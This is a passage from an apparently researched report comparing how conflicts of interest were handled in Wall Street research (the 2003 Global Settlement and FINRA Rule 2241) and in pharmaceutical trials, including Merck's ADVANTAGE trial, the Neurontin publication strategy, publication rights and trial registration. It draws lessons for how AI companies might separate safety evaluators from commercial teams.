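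An earlier study, *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009), found more mixed results when it examined the settlement and the industry rules together. Affiliated analysts were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic ratings, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Affiliated analysts have also been more reluctant than others to downgrade a company after unexpectedly poor earnings.

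The two studies disagree about banks outside the settlement, where Corwin and colleagues still found too many optimistic ratings. This may be because they defined affiliation more broadly and analysed the two groups of banks separately. Both found that affiliated analysts still avoided giving bad news, at least at some banks. That makes sense, because a client is likely to notice a "sell" rating from its own bank far more than a missing "buy".

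### Rival explanations

The most obvious alternative explanation is the stock market crash. Barber, Trueman and colleagues (2006), in *Buys, holds, and sells*, found that the share of buy ratings rose substantially between 1996 and 2000 and then fell steadily from the middle of 2000. The fall began about two years before the industry rules and nearly three years before the settlement. Comparing buy ratings in 2000 with those in 2004 would credit the settlement with a decline that was already well under way.

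Barber and colleagues attribute at least part of the decline to the rule that made brokers disclose what share of their ratings were buys. That seems plausible, since a bank would look foolish printing "95% buy" on its reports. But the rule can account for only the later part of the decline, and because it applied to all brokers, it cannot explain why bias fell so much more at the settlement banks.

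The crash could have reduced favouritism indirectly. Fewer companies sell shares in a falling market, so banks have less business to win and less reason to flatter companies. This should have affected both groups of banks, though perhaps not equally.

Comparing American analysts with foreign ones offers another check on the settlement's effect, because the crash also reached countries where the settlement had no direct force. After it took effect, American analysts whose banks were advising on a merger became less optimistic relative to other analysts, and the change was significantly greater than in Britain and Australia. This result holds over the 180 days around a merger announcement, but the evidence for the 90 days before the announcement is mixed. That weakens the case for the settlement, because by then the bank has usually been hired and the conflict already exists. The comparison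 also includes few affiliated analysts in Britain, and it cannot separate the settlement's effect from that of the American industry rules introduced at about the same time.

Corwin and colleagues found that a change in the rating scale did not explain their results. After the settlement, many brokers replaced their five possible ratings with three. This left analysts less room to rate a favoured company slightly above the rest, which could have made their advice look less biased when it wasn't.

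The settlement banks may also have differed from the others to begin with, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. Regulators pursued twelve large, prominent firms with embarrassing evidence against them. If those banks had been behaving unusually badly in the years before the investigation, some of the bad behaviour would probably have faded anyway. The strong bias at the other banks before 2003 makes this less likely to be the main explanation, but doesn't rule it out.

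Finally, the banks were punished at the same time as they had to wall off their analysts. Knowledge at Wharton noted that the $100 million payment would hardly affect Merrill's profits, but that its share price had fallen by more than 20% since the emails came out. That drop would have given executives a reason to keep analysts honest even without a firewall. Corwin and colleagues attribute their results to the higher expected cost of biased research, which includes both the new restrictions and the fear of being caught again.

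None of these studies can separate the effect of the walls from the effect of the punishment, because every bank that got one also got the other. If the walls caused most of the improvement, an AI company could get the benefit by building them voluntarily. If fear of punishment caused most of it, the same walls might achieve much less at a company that no regulator had punished, and its result might look more like that of the banks outside the settlement.

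### What the reforms cost

Kadan and colleagues found that ratings became less informative to investors overall. Optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, but neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative.

Part of the reason is that investors learn more from a rating when it is unusual for the person giving it. Barber and colleagues analysed 438,000 recommendations from 463 banks and brokers, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better*. Buy recommendations from the brokers who gave the fewest of them outperformed those from the most generous brokers by an average of 0.5 percentage points a month. The reverse held for downgrades, where investors did better by 0.46 points a month if they followed the brokers who were usually optimistic.

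So when sell ratings become routine, investors will learn less from each one, even if analysts are just as skilful and more honest than before. The shorter rating scale probably added to this problem, because analysts with only three ratings cannot distinguish a good company from an excellent one. A safety team could face the same trade-off. If independence led it to raise many more concerns, executives might give each one less attention.

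Skilled people also left. Hedge Fund Alpha's *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures* introduces research on the top-ranked analysts who left after the settlement and how their exits affected the markets. They had a clear financial reason to leave. Before the reforms, an analyst who brought in banking business could make millions of dollars, while one who did not made hundreds of thousands, according to Kent Womack of Dartmouth's business school. A rule that cuts the pay of the analysts who bring in the most business will tend to drive out the most famous ones.

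If these analysts had become stars through insight, their departure may help explain why ratings became less informative. If they had become stars through closeness to companies and bankers, their departure may have helped reduce bias, since the bias that remained after 2003 came from analysts who had been there before. Both explanations are probably true of some people. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom hold valuable shares, so they should expect similar departures if separation means lower pay.

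Officials have also blamed the settlement for a larger harm. Uyeda (2025), in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, argues that it is no coincidence that Wall Street has produced much less research since 2004, especially on small and medium-sized companies. Mark Uyeda was then an SEC commissioner and was arguing for an end to the restrictions. If the settlement was the cause, research should have shrunk more at the twelve banks than elsewhere, but he doesn't compare them. Uyeda himself mentions European rules that also affect how American brokers sell research, and other regulators attribute the decline to several factors.

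### Ways around the wall

Womack predicted one of the weaknesses in 2002. He thought it "inconceivable" that the executives who set analysts' pay, even if they worked outside banking, would ignore how much banking business the analysts attracted. The settlement tried to prevent this by making managers record the reasons for each pay decision. But it let pay depend on the whole firm's revenue, which includes banking.

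How much this matters depends on the size of the firm. Suppose a deal earns $10 million in fees, and an analyst's $1 million bonus rises in proportion to the firm's revenue. The deal raises the bonus by 0.1%, or $1,000, at a bank with $10 billion in revenue, and by 2%, or $20,000, at a bank with $500 million. Few people would bias a rating for $1,000. An AI company is more like the small bank, because the success of one model can change the value of every employee's shares.

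Favouritism can also move into forms that the rules cover less closely. After the settlement, analysts began to make wide use of "top picks", a label for their favourite shares among those they rated a buy. *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* found that these shares were more likely than others to belong to the bank's own clients. Yet they also performed better than ordinary buy ratings, so the label also gave investors back some of the detail they had lost with the shorter rating scale. Large institutions, unlike small investors, could tell the good picks from the bad ones, which were more likely to serve the analyst's or the bank's own strategy.

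The same difference between investors affected how much harm biased ratings did. Agrawal and Chen (2008) found in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter* that share prices and trading volumes reacted less to advice from conflicted analysts, even during the internet bubble. Investors as a whole seemed to know which analysts to distrust. But an investor who took every recommendation literally would have lost money, and would have lost more by following affiliated analysts. Outsiders are less able to discount an AI company's safety claims than professional investors were to discount biased ratings, because a dozen analysts may rate one company's shares, while often only the developer has tested a new model thoroughly.

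The clearest evasion involved Toys "R" Us, which was planning to sell shares to the public and invited ten banks to compete for the work in April 2010. It wanted to know whether each bank's analyst agreed with its bankers about what the company was worth. The rules kept analysts out of pitches, and none attended the meetings with the bankers, as Davis Polk's *FINRA Settles with Wall Street Banks* (2014) points out. Instead, the company asked the analysts to present separately to its managers and owners on 5 May.

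The banks understood that these presentations would help to decide who got the work. Toys "R" Us offered all ten a role and then cancelled the share sale. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) took over the regulation of brokers and has served as a model for proposed AI standards bodies. It found that all ten banks had offered favourable research in return for a role, openly or by implication, and in December 2014 it fined them a total of $43.5 million. It also found that six of them had inadequate procedures for supervising analysts' part in pitches. The banks neither admitted nor denied the findings.

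Seven of the ten banks, including Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan and Citigroup, were parties to the Global Settlement, which clearly banned analysts from communicating with companies to win business. These presentations took place within months of the end of Corwin and colleagues' data. In that data, the settlement banks no longer showed any bias in their ratings. A researcher who looked only at ratings would have concluded that the problem was over, even though analysts at the same banks were privately promising favourable coverage.

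One deal can't show how common this was, but in this case the pressure came from the client, who asked for the presentations. Separating bankers from analysts does little to stop pressure from a client who can approach both. Womack had also worried about outside pressure, and thought that company managers who refused to speak to critical analysts were a bigger problem than the bankers.

### The end of the settlement

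The regulators meant the restrictions to be temporary. Under the undertakings, new rules were expected to replace them, and after October 2008 the SEC would normally agree to drop any that remained, unless this would harm the public interest. In 2010 the banks tried to end them, but the SEC rejected the full request and accepted the removal of some provisions, according to Cydney Posner, a lawyer at the firm Cooley. A court approved those changes that March.

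In 2015 FINRA adopted Rule 2241, which covers conflicts of interest at all the brokers it regulates, and the banks could now cite it as a replacement for the settlement. In June 2025 Piper Sandler and Stifel, the successors to the two smallest banks in the settlement, asked a court to release them. According to Stempel, they argued that nearly all their rivals followed looser rules and that compliance costs left some banks unable to afford research on small companies. The larger banks also asked to be released in December.

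Some of the restrictions did sound absurd by then. According to examples the law firm Ropes & Gray lists from the banks' motions, a banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public conference call, or listen silently while an analyst spoke to a company's managers. The rule about dial-in details is hard to defend, but the rule against listening is less trivial than the banks suggested, because an analyst may ask gentler questions if a banker who wants the company's business is listening.

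The replacement keeps most of the barriers but relaxes the one between people:

| Subject | Global Settlement | Rule 2241 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations between bankers and analysts | Banned, with listed exceptions that often require a chaperone | Allowed if the firm's own barriers and procedures manage the conflict |
| Pay | Bankers have no say | Bankers have no say |
| Winning business | Analysts may not take part | Analysts may not take part |
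| Draft reports | Firewall keeps bankers away | Bankers may not review them |
| Other conflicts of interest | Mainly concerned with investment banking | Firms must identify and manage any material conflict |
| Firms covered | Twelve at first, fewer after mergers and failures | The surviving settlement banks and more than 250 others |

On 5 December 2025 the SEC (2025) agreed to end the remaining undertakings. It told the court that it was acting "without adopting or joining" the banks' motion. Its own reasons were that the settlement had always allowed for later changes and that Rule 2241 addressed the same concerns. Judge Jennifer Rochon granted the request in Merrill's case on 16 December.

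Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, criticised the decision in the Wall Street Journal and was especially worried about losing the chaperones. He had already told the makers of Frontline's *The Wall Street Fix* in 2003 that the settlement meant little without a complete separation of research from investment banking.

In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied that Levitt's own example, the Toys "R" Us affair, showed the settlement was obsolete. He argued that it had not stopped the banks that signed it from misbehaving, and that FINRA had punished them under its own rules. He added that regulators had brought none of their later research cases under the settlement. The settlement did fail to prevent the misconduct, but so did FINRA's rules at the time, at all ten banks, so the case gives no reason to prefer either. And although enforcement cases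 show that a regulator is willing to act, they don't show how much bias it misses.

The best evidence on that question is not encouraging for the replacement. Corwin and colleagues compared the two systems and found that bias persisted at the banks that had only the industry rules. Those rules were the predecessors of Rule 2241, which is stricter in several ways, and the data end six years before it began, so the newer rule may work better. But the SEC cited no measurement of bias under Rule 2241 in either its announcement or its notice to the court, and two rules can address the same conflict without reducing it equally.

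The industry wants to loosen Rule 2241 too. In *Form Meets Function* (2025), SIFMA, the main lobby group for American securities firms, asked FINRA to replace some specific warnings about conflicts with a standard statement that the firm may do business with the company. It also asked FINRA to drop the requirement to disclose when an analyst's pay depends on banking revenue, since the rules already ban such pay. FINRA held a meeting on its research rules in January 2026, and its October 2026 agenda lists a plan to streamline them, though FINRA was still collecting opinions.

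It is too early to know how the change has affected ratings. Corwin and colleagues published their results fourteen years after the settlement, and one year of ratings may be too little to detect a small bias. The end of the undertakings creates a new experiment because the walls were removed without a new scandal or fine. If the walls were limiting bias, it should return at the former settlement banks and stay about the same elsewhere. If the improvement came from hiring and training, ratings may stay fair until a new generation of analysts arrives. Loosening Rule 2241 in the meantime would change the rules for both groups and make the result much harder to interpret.

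## Did separating medical affairs from sales make drug companies' science more reliable?

Nobody appears to have measured whether the separation made drug companies' research more reliable. The companies moved their medical staff away from sales gradually, and mostly by choice, so researchers have no clean comparison like the one between the settlement banks and other banks. Documents from lawsuits show a lot about how marketing staff influenced research at two large companies, but not whether research improved after medical staff were separated from sales.

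### What medical affairs does

Medical affairs staff answer doctors' technical questions, run or fund studies of drugs already on sale, and help publish the results. Some of them, called medical science liaisons, visit doctors as sales representatives do, but they are supposed to discuss evidence rather than sell.

Medical affairs used to be closer to sales. According to *Evolving role of pharmaceutical physicians in medical evidence and education* (2018), it mainly connected commercial teams with the company's researchers, and other departments sometimes managed it.

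American law gave companies a reason to separate medical affairs from sales. A company may generally promote a drug only for uses that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, although doctors may prescribe it for other, "off-label" uses. A sales representative who answers a doctor's question about an off-label use may be promoting the drug illegally. A medical department can answer with less legal risk, provided the company didn't prompt the question.

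The anti-kickback statute also makes it a crime to pay someone to prescribe or recommend a product that a federal health programme pays for. The payment is illegal if even one of its purposes is to win business. A research grant to a doctor who prescribes the company's drugs could easily break this law, and the grant looks much worse if a sales manager chose the recipient.

In May 2003 the inspector general of the US health department, who investigates fraud against government health programmes, published guidance for drug makers in the Federal Register (2003). The inspector general advised them to keep sales and marketing staff away from decisions about grants and research contracts, and listed some signs of questionable research:

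- Marketers or sales agents started or directed it.
- The company's own scientists never reviewed it.
- It duplicated earlier work unnecessarily, or the company needed it only to generate business.
- The company studied a drug already on sale as a pretence for promoting it.

The HHS Office of Inspector General described this guidance as voluntary. Law360's *Reexamining Biopharma Medical-Commercial Separation* (2022) explains that no US law or regulation expressly requires companies to separate the two functions. Many companies separated them to reduce their legal risk. The 2018 review states that strict regulations require the separation, which may be true in other countries but overstates what US law requires.

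The legal motive for the barrier gives little reason to expect more accurate science. To defend itself against prosecution, a company needs to show that sales staff did not award a grant or answer a question, and it can do that without making the science more accurate.

### Corporate integrity agreements

Some companies accused of fraud have had to accept binding versions of this advice in corporate integrity agreements, which are settlements that impose compliance duties, usually for several years. Pfizer signed one in 2009, when it agreed to pay $2.3 billion over illegal promotion of its drugs (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History*).

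Under the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with Pfizer, sales representatives had to refer every question about off-label uses to the company's medical information department. The department had to record what each doctor asked, what Pfizer sent back and which representative passed on the request. If one representative passed on too many requests, the system raised an alert, presumably because the representative might be prompting doctors to ask. Pfizer also had to invite doctors to report any material they had not requested.

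The agreement also required the head of compliance to report directly to the chief executive, and not to work under the company's top lawyer or finance chief. The head of compliance could go to the board's audit committee at any time.

Pfizer's 2004 agreement was still in force when it signed the new one, and Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Settlement Means New Oversight; Does It Mean A New Marketing Plan?* (2009) suggested that the government might be hoping a third agreement would work. The inspector general's website lists a *Corporate Integrity Agreement with Pfizer Inc. (#4)*, linked to a $23.85 million settlement over kickbacks.

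The inspector general still uses these agreements and presented a new template in April 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Inside OIG’s New CIA Template* (2026) notes that an agreement technically binds only the company that signs it.

### How companies separate the two functions

In a fully separated company, medical staff report to a senior doctor or scientist who has no responsibility for sales. At an industry compliance conference in October 2025, 63% of poll respondents said their companies kept the two functions completely separate. The other 37% said the field staff were separate but some senior roles overlapped. The Global Settlement allowed a similar overlap in senior roles.

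These figures come from Porzio, Bromberg & Newman's *Medical/Commercial Activities and Interactions* (2025), which was written by participants in the session and calls the responses "not scientific". It does not give the number of respondents. People who attend a compliance conference probably work for companies that take compliance seriously, and they may have described their company's official structure more than what happens day to day. The poll is decent evidence that separation is common, but the true figure could be well below 63%.

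Pay matters as much as reporting lines. A medical liaison whose bonus rose with prescriptions would have the same incentive as a sales representative. Companies have traditionally judged the two groups by different measures of success, according to Lal and Dwyer's *A New Era of Medical Affairs–Commercial Collaboration*.

Grants are harder to protect from company influence, because a company can still gain influence after the money is awarded. At the National Academies workshop, Sah described a hospital where companies paid into a central fund and doctors applied to the fund for research money. This should have kept doctors from knowing which company had funded them. But after each award, the hospital revealed the source and the doctor had to write a thank-you note. Two other institutions tried to pool money this way, and the companies withdrew their funding.

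Insurers and other organisations that pay for drugs often want a single presentation that covers both the science and the cost, so companies need rules for meetings that include both medical and commercial staff. In the conference poll, 56% said their companies let both teams attend the whole meeting but limited what commercial staff could do while colleagues presented data on unapproved products. Another 20% said commercial staff had to leave for that part, and 24% said their companies did not allow joint meetings.

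### Merck's ADVANTAGE trial

In 1999, as Merck was launching the painkiller Vioxx, it ran a trial called ADVANTAGE comparing the drug's effects on the stomach and gut with those of naproxen, an older painkiller. According to the trade magazine MM+M, 600 investigators enrolled 5,557 patients with osteoarthritis for three months.

*The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* (Hill, Ross and colleagues, 2008) concluded that Merck's ADVANTAGE study was a seeding trial, a study that looks like science but mainly serves to get doctors prescribing a drug. The paper found that Merck's marketing division had designed the trial and had collected, analyzed and published the data. It also found that Merck had hidden the marketing purpose from the patients, the doctors and the ethics boards that approved the research.

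*Bad seed?* (2008) drew on about a million documents that Merck had handed over in lawsuits. The researchers searched them for terms such as "seeding trial", read about 2,000 of the results and identified about 100 that were relevant. One was a form nominating marketing employees for an award. It listed an objective of the trial as getting important doctors to try Vioxx, to "accelerate uptake". In another, an employee wrote that the trial might be a seeding study, "but let's not call it that in our internal documents". The head of Merck's research laboratories called the trial "intellectually redundant".

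Merck denied the accusation and pointed out that the researchers had worked as paid consultants for people suing the company. Merck executive Jonathan Edelman said nobody had yet compared the two drugs in ordinary doctors' offices. He said the research chief's remark was about the trial's results on heart problems, and that the employee who mentioned seeding had misunderstood the term. He also said the medical and scientific affairs department of Merck's US Human Health division had designed and run the trial, with approval from the company's heads of clinical research, statistics and regulatory affairs.

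Merck's last point may be true, but it is not very reassuring, because Merck's own statement described scientific research and marketing as departments of the same US Human Health organisation. If the medical department did run ADVANTAGE, then a separately named department in the same division as marketing produced a trial that suited the marketers very well. An AI company could make the same mistake by giving a safety team its own name and manager but placing it inside the product division.

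Hill himself said the science in ADVANTAGE was sound, though a larger Merck trial called VIGOR was better designed. He objected that Merck already had, or was about to get, better answers to the trial's question, and that patients took a risk without knowing why the company wanted them to. Commercial pressure had affected the choice of question, so anyone who checked only whether the published numbers were right would have missed the problem.

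Nobody knows how many trials resemble ADVANTAGE. According to *Clinical drug trials in general practice*, companies usually hide the marketing motives behind such trials, and most known cases came to light through lawsuit documents. That study examined a suspected case in Norway and had to rely on outward signs, such as the recruitment of around 400 family doctors who each enrolled only a handful of patients.

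### Pfizer's Neurontin trials

The records on Neurontin (gabapentin), an epilepsy drug, contain stronger evidence that marketers affected what doctors read. The FDA approved the drug in 1993, and its first maker, Parke-Davis, became part of Pfizer in 2000. In 2004 a Pfizer subsidiary paid $430 million to resolve charges that it had promoted Neurontin for unapproved uses, according to NEJM Clinician. Later lawsuits uncovered thousands of pages of emails, trial plans and internal reports.

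*Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* (Vedula, Goldman and colleagues, 2012) used these records to study trials for migraine, bipolar disorder and two kinds of pain. Before running the trials, the company compared two ways to increase sales for each use. It could seek FDA approval, or it could run trials and spread the results through medical journals, which it called a publication strategy. For migraine, staff recommended the publication strategy because approval would come too close to the end of the patent. They proposed publishing the results "if positive".

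The company sponsored 21 trials for these uses, and 8 were never published. For 12 of the published trials, the researchers could compare the article with internal documents. A trial's plan names a primary outcome, the main result used to judge whether the treatment worked. In 8 of the 12 trials, the published primary outcome differed from the planned one.

Changing the outcome matters because a trial measures many things, and some will look good by luck. Suppose a useless drug is tested on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks like a success is

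$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

If the company may choose its main outcome afterwards, it can usually find something to celebrate.

A drug company can also choose which patients to count. The standard method is to analyse all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stopped taking the drug. Vedula, Li and Dickersin (2013), in *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents*, found six definitions of this method in the Neurontin plans and articles, and none matched the accepted one. In one migraine trial, 145 patients took part but the published main analysis covered only 87.

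Excluding patients who stop taking a drug can make it look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 patients take a drug, 30 stop because of side effects, and 40 of the remaining 70 improve. The success rate is 40% if all 100 patients are included, but 57% if only the 70 who stayed on the drug are.

The emails are most revealing about publication delays. In February 2000 an internal report on a trial of 325 patients with diabetic nerve pain found no significant benefit on the primary outcome. A senior marketing manager wrote that marketing was "not interested at all in having this paper published because it is negative". The company did not submit an article to a journal until March 2002. In another case, Pfizer knew of disappointing results by September 2001 and the lead investigator was keen to publish, but the full article did not appear until August 2008.

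Pfizer's medical staff did not keep marketing out of its articles. Under a 2002 procedure for some articles, people from the medical and marketing divisions sat on the team that coordinated each one, and a committee checked that the text fitted current product messages. Documents about training Parke-Davis's medical liaisons include the advice that "nothing gets a doc more interested in a drug than a study".

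Pfizer denied that it had tried to mislead doctors, and noted that the comparison of planned and published outcomes came from a report written for a lawsuit (ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*). Some of the outside investigators, Gordh, Jensen and Kalso (2010), strongly disagreed in *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin* that their trial was an example of a mismatch between planned and published outcomes.

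Vedula and colleagues accept that they cannot be certain the emails caused the biases they found, and they did not study other companies. One of them had been an expert witness against Pfizer. The evidence on timing is still hard to dismiss, because marketing staff put their reasons for delay in writing and the delays followed. The changed outcomes are weaker evidence, because investigators sometimes have good scientific reasons to revise a plan.

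### The study that seems to be missing

Researchers could use the Neurontin method to test the barrier. They would count the mismatches between planned and published outcomes at many companies, then make the same kind of before-and-after comparison that Corwin and colleagues made for banks. No published study seems to have used this or any other method to measure whether separation reduced biased findings.

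Measuring the effect of separation would be difficult because companies did not all separate on a known date, and the most careful may have moved first. Internal documents usually become public only when someone sues, so they come from companies already under suspicion. Public registration of trials also spread in the same period and could by itself have reduced the mismatches between planned and published outcomes. But registration has made the planned outcomes of many trials public, so researchers mainly lack a record of when and how each company changed its structure.

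Compliance records are plentiful, but they don't measure whether a company's science is reliable. Pfizer's agreement required the board's audit committee to state each year whether the compliance programme was effective, meaning that it met the legal requirements. The company also had to count inquiries and investigate alerts. A fall in alerts could mean that sales representatives had stopped prompting doctors to ask about off-label uses, or that they had learned to stay below the threshold, but it wouldn't show whether Pfizer's next published trial was accurate.

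Repeated settlements are also poor evidence. Settlements often concern behaviour from years before, and a company that stops paying kickbacks could still withhold the results of a negative trial. Pfizer did keep signing new agreements, which suggests that the earlier ones did not deter every kind of misconduct.

### Bias in company-sponsored trials

The evidence is much better on whether drug companies' research favours their own products. The current version of Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

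The table gives risk ratios, which show how much more often something happened in industry-sponsored studies. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Finding | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on benefits favoured the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
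| Conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

So if 50 out of 100 independently sponsored studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for benefits and low for conclusions. The figure for harms is too uncertain to be useful.

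Industry-sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks of their methods and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment), so sloppy methods do not explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues conclude that the standard checks miss some kinds of bias. For example, a company can run a careful trial against a weak rival treatment or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Part of the gap could also arise without bias if companies mostly pay to test products they have good reason to expect will work.

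The review can't show whether separation helped, because it treats all companies as one group. An average ratio of 1.27 could mean that the ratio was 1.27 at every company, or that it was, for example, 1.40 at companies without separation and 1.15 at companies with it. Many of the trials also took place before separation became common.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Heavily cited trials are not typical, since successful new drugs attract attention, but the gap suggests that sponsor bias has persisted even as separation has spread. In the same study, trials analysed only by company staff favoured the sponsor slightly more often than the rest, 93% against 87%, but the difference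 could easily be due to chance.

Completely separating medical affairs from sales would probably still leave some sponsor bias. Both departments belong to a company that gains when the drug sells, and many of the most important trials come from a third department, research and development. An AI company that separated its evaluators from its sales staff would have a similar problem, because its researchers and executives also want the model to be released.

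### The push for closer collaboration

Some people in the industry now want medical and commercial staff to work together more closely. Lal and Dwyer report that 78% of medical affairs leaders they surveyed have seen greater openness and collaboration between the two. They argue that this avoids duplicated visits to doctors, saves money and brings scientific evidence into marketing plans earlier. The last argument is a good one, because medical staff who see an advertising claim only when it is finished can object to it but will struggle to change the thinking behind it.

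Regulators have also left room for more overlap. FDA guidance from 2025 recommends that companies keep scientific information on off-label uses separate from promotion and have specially trained staff share it, but it does not specify their department. In the conference poll, 29% of respondents said their companies let commercial staff distribute other people's publications on off-label uses, while 58% said theirs left this to medical affairs.

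Lal and Dwyer go further and call for shared performance measures that link medical affairs' scientific work to the company's wider results. This could undo much of the separation even if reporting lines stayed the same. If a medical team's success depends on how well a drug launch goes, its members have a reason to play down a disappointing study, even if nobody from sales contacts them. Nearly half of the medical affairs professionals in the survey said they were somewhat cautious about collaborating because they feared being seen as "commercially biased".

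The evidence for collaboration is also thin. Lal works for Indegene, which sells services to drug makers and sponsors the council whose members answered the survey. Dwyer is a consultant who chairs that council. Lal and Dwyer's main example is a project at a company they cannot name, which they say improved engagement between teams, sped up the review of materials and left doctors more satisfied. They don't report whether doctors received more accurate information.

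A company could get many of the benefits of medical and sales staff working together without giving them shared targets. Sales staff could pass on doctors' questions, and medical staff could correct marketing plans early, while someone outside sales still decided medical staff's pay, which studies to fund and when to publish. The Neurontin emails suggest that control over when to publish matters most, because marketing staff kept a negative trial out of the journals for years without needing to change any data.

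## What did publication rights and trial registration change in medicine?

Registering drug trials in advance has probably made their results harder to distort, although in a typical survey about a third of published trials have a different main outcome from the one registered. Researchers know less about the effects of contracts that let scientists publish, because they have counted how often companies kept control but have not measured what difference it made. Disclosing who paid for a study or piece of advice can reduce bias or increase it. All three protections apply to findings, so a company could adopt them without changing who reports to whom.

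### Who controls the article

When a drug company pays a hospital or university to run a trial, the contract and the protocol (the trial's written plan) determine who owns the data and who may publish. *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined 44 protocols for company-initiated trials from 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the article. Another 18 contained other constraints. None of the published articles mentioned any of these constraints.

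The researchers also looked at 44 protocols from 2004. Of these, 61% gave the sponsor ownership or approval and 32% had other constraints, according to *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006). The rise from 50% to 61% amounts to five trials and could be chance, but trial investigators had clearly not gained more freedom. *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) reported that a Danish drug industry body responded by formally accusing the researchers of scientific misconduct.

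*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 protocols for trials with company involvement, approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of the 456 (86%) let the company block articles or at least review them. The protocols were too ambiguous for the researchers to separate these two rights, so the share that gave companies a veto may have been much lower than 86%.

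Readers of the published articles rarely learned about these terms. Kasenda and colleagues compared the protocols and articles of 268 trials and found that 197 articles did not mention the agreement. In another 25, the authors' statement suggested they had been free to publish, but 18 of the corresponding protocols contained a restriction.

Some restrictions on publication are reasonable. If 30 hospitals take part in a trial, one hospital that publishes its own patients' results early could mislead doctors. Kasenda and colleagues accept restrictions that prevent this, as well as short delays for patent applications, but argue that such limits should expire. They did not ask researchers whether companies had used their powers to restrict publication.

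*Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined the 200 most recent trials in leading medical journals that were fully funded by companies and had at least one academic author. Company employees co-authored 87% of the articles. The funder helped analyse the data in 73% of the trials, while academics did so in only 40%. Academics ran every stage without the funder or its contractors in only eight trials.

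Eighty of the 200 lead academics answered a survey. About a third said academics had the final say on the trial's design. Three reported that the funder had delayed publication, and nine reported disagreements, mostly minor. One described a sponsor that wanted to "postpone and change the wording". Another said the academics had insisted on a placebo group and the sponsor had eventually agreed. Most respondents were still working with the funder or would do so again.

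These answers probably understate the problem. Every trial in the sample had reached a leading journal, so the sample could not include an academic whose sponsor had blocked the article. More than half of the academics did not answer, and 83% of the full group had other financial ties to the funder. In *Shining a light on industry collaboration*, a commentary on the study, Rasmussen and Lundh (2018) add that a few of the academics had since gone to work for industry full time and declined to take part.

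The survey also shows how a company can keep influence after giving up its veto. Eight academics said their contracts let the funder comment on the article but not reject it. In six of those eight trials, company employees were co-authors, who normally have to approve the final text. An AI company could gain the same power over an outside evaluator by proposing a joint paper. A company can also keep influence by limiting access to data, since researchers who rely on its statisticians can publish only what those statisticians calculate.

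Medical journal editors have opposed these contracts since at least 2001, when ICMJE's *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* condemned agreements that require the sponsor's consent to publish. In a 2004 survey that Kasenda and colleagues cite, about 85% of 107 American medical schools said they would refuse to let a sponsor revise articles or decide whether to publish. But none of these studies compared the findings of trials with and without publication rights, so they don't show how much bias those rights remove.

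### How registration works

A publication right protects a researcher who wants to publish. Registration also helps when the researcher would rather not, because it creates a public record before anyone knows the result. It works in three steps:

1. Before enrolling patients, the researchers enter the trial in a public register, stating its main outcome and when they will measure it.
2. They run the trial, usually measuring many other things as well.
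3. When they publish, readers can compare the article with the dated entry.

If a drug fails to prevent heart attacks but lowers blood pressure, the researchers can still report the lower blood pressure. But if they present it as the purpose of the trial, others can check the registry entry and notice the change. The entry also shows that the trial exists, so a company cannot hide a bad result simply by never mentioning the trial.

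The main American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, American law now requires researchers to register many drug and device trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must report summary results within 12 months of finishing data collection on the main outcome.

### Why successful heart trials became rare

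The most striking evidence for registration comes from large heart trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, an American government agency. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 such trials of drugs or dietary supplements. None of the 30 published before 2000 had been registered before publication, while all 25 published later had been.

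| Result on the main outcome | Before 2000 | 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

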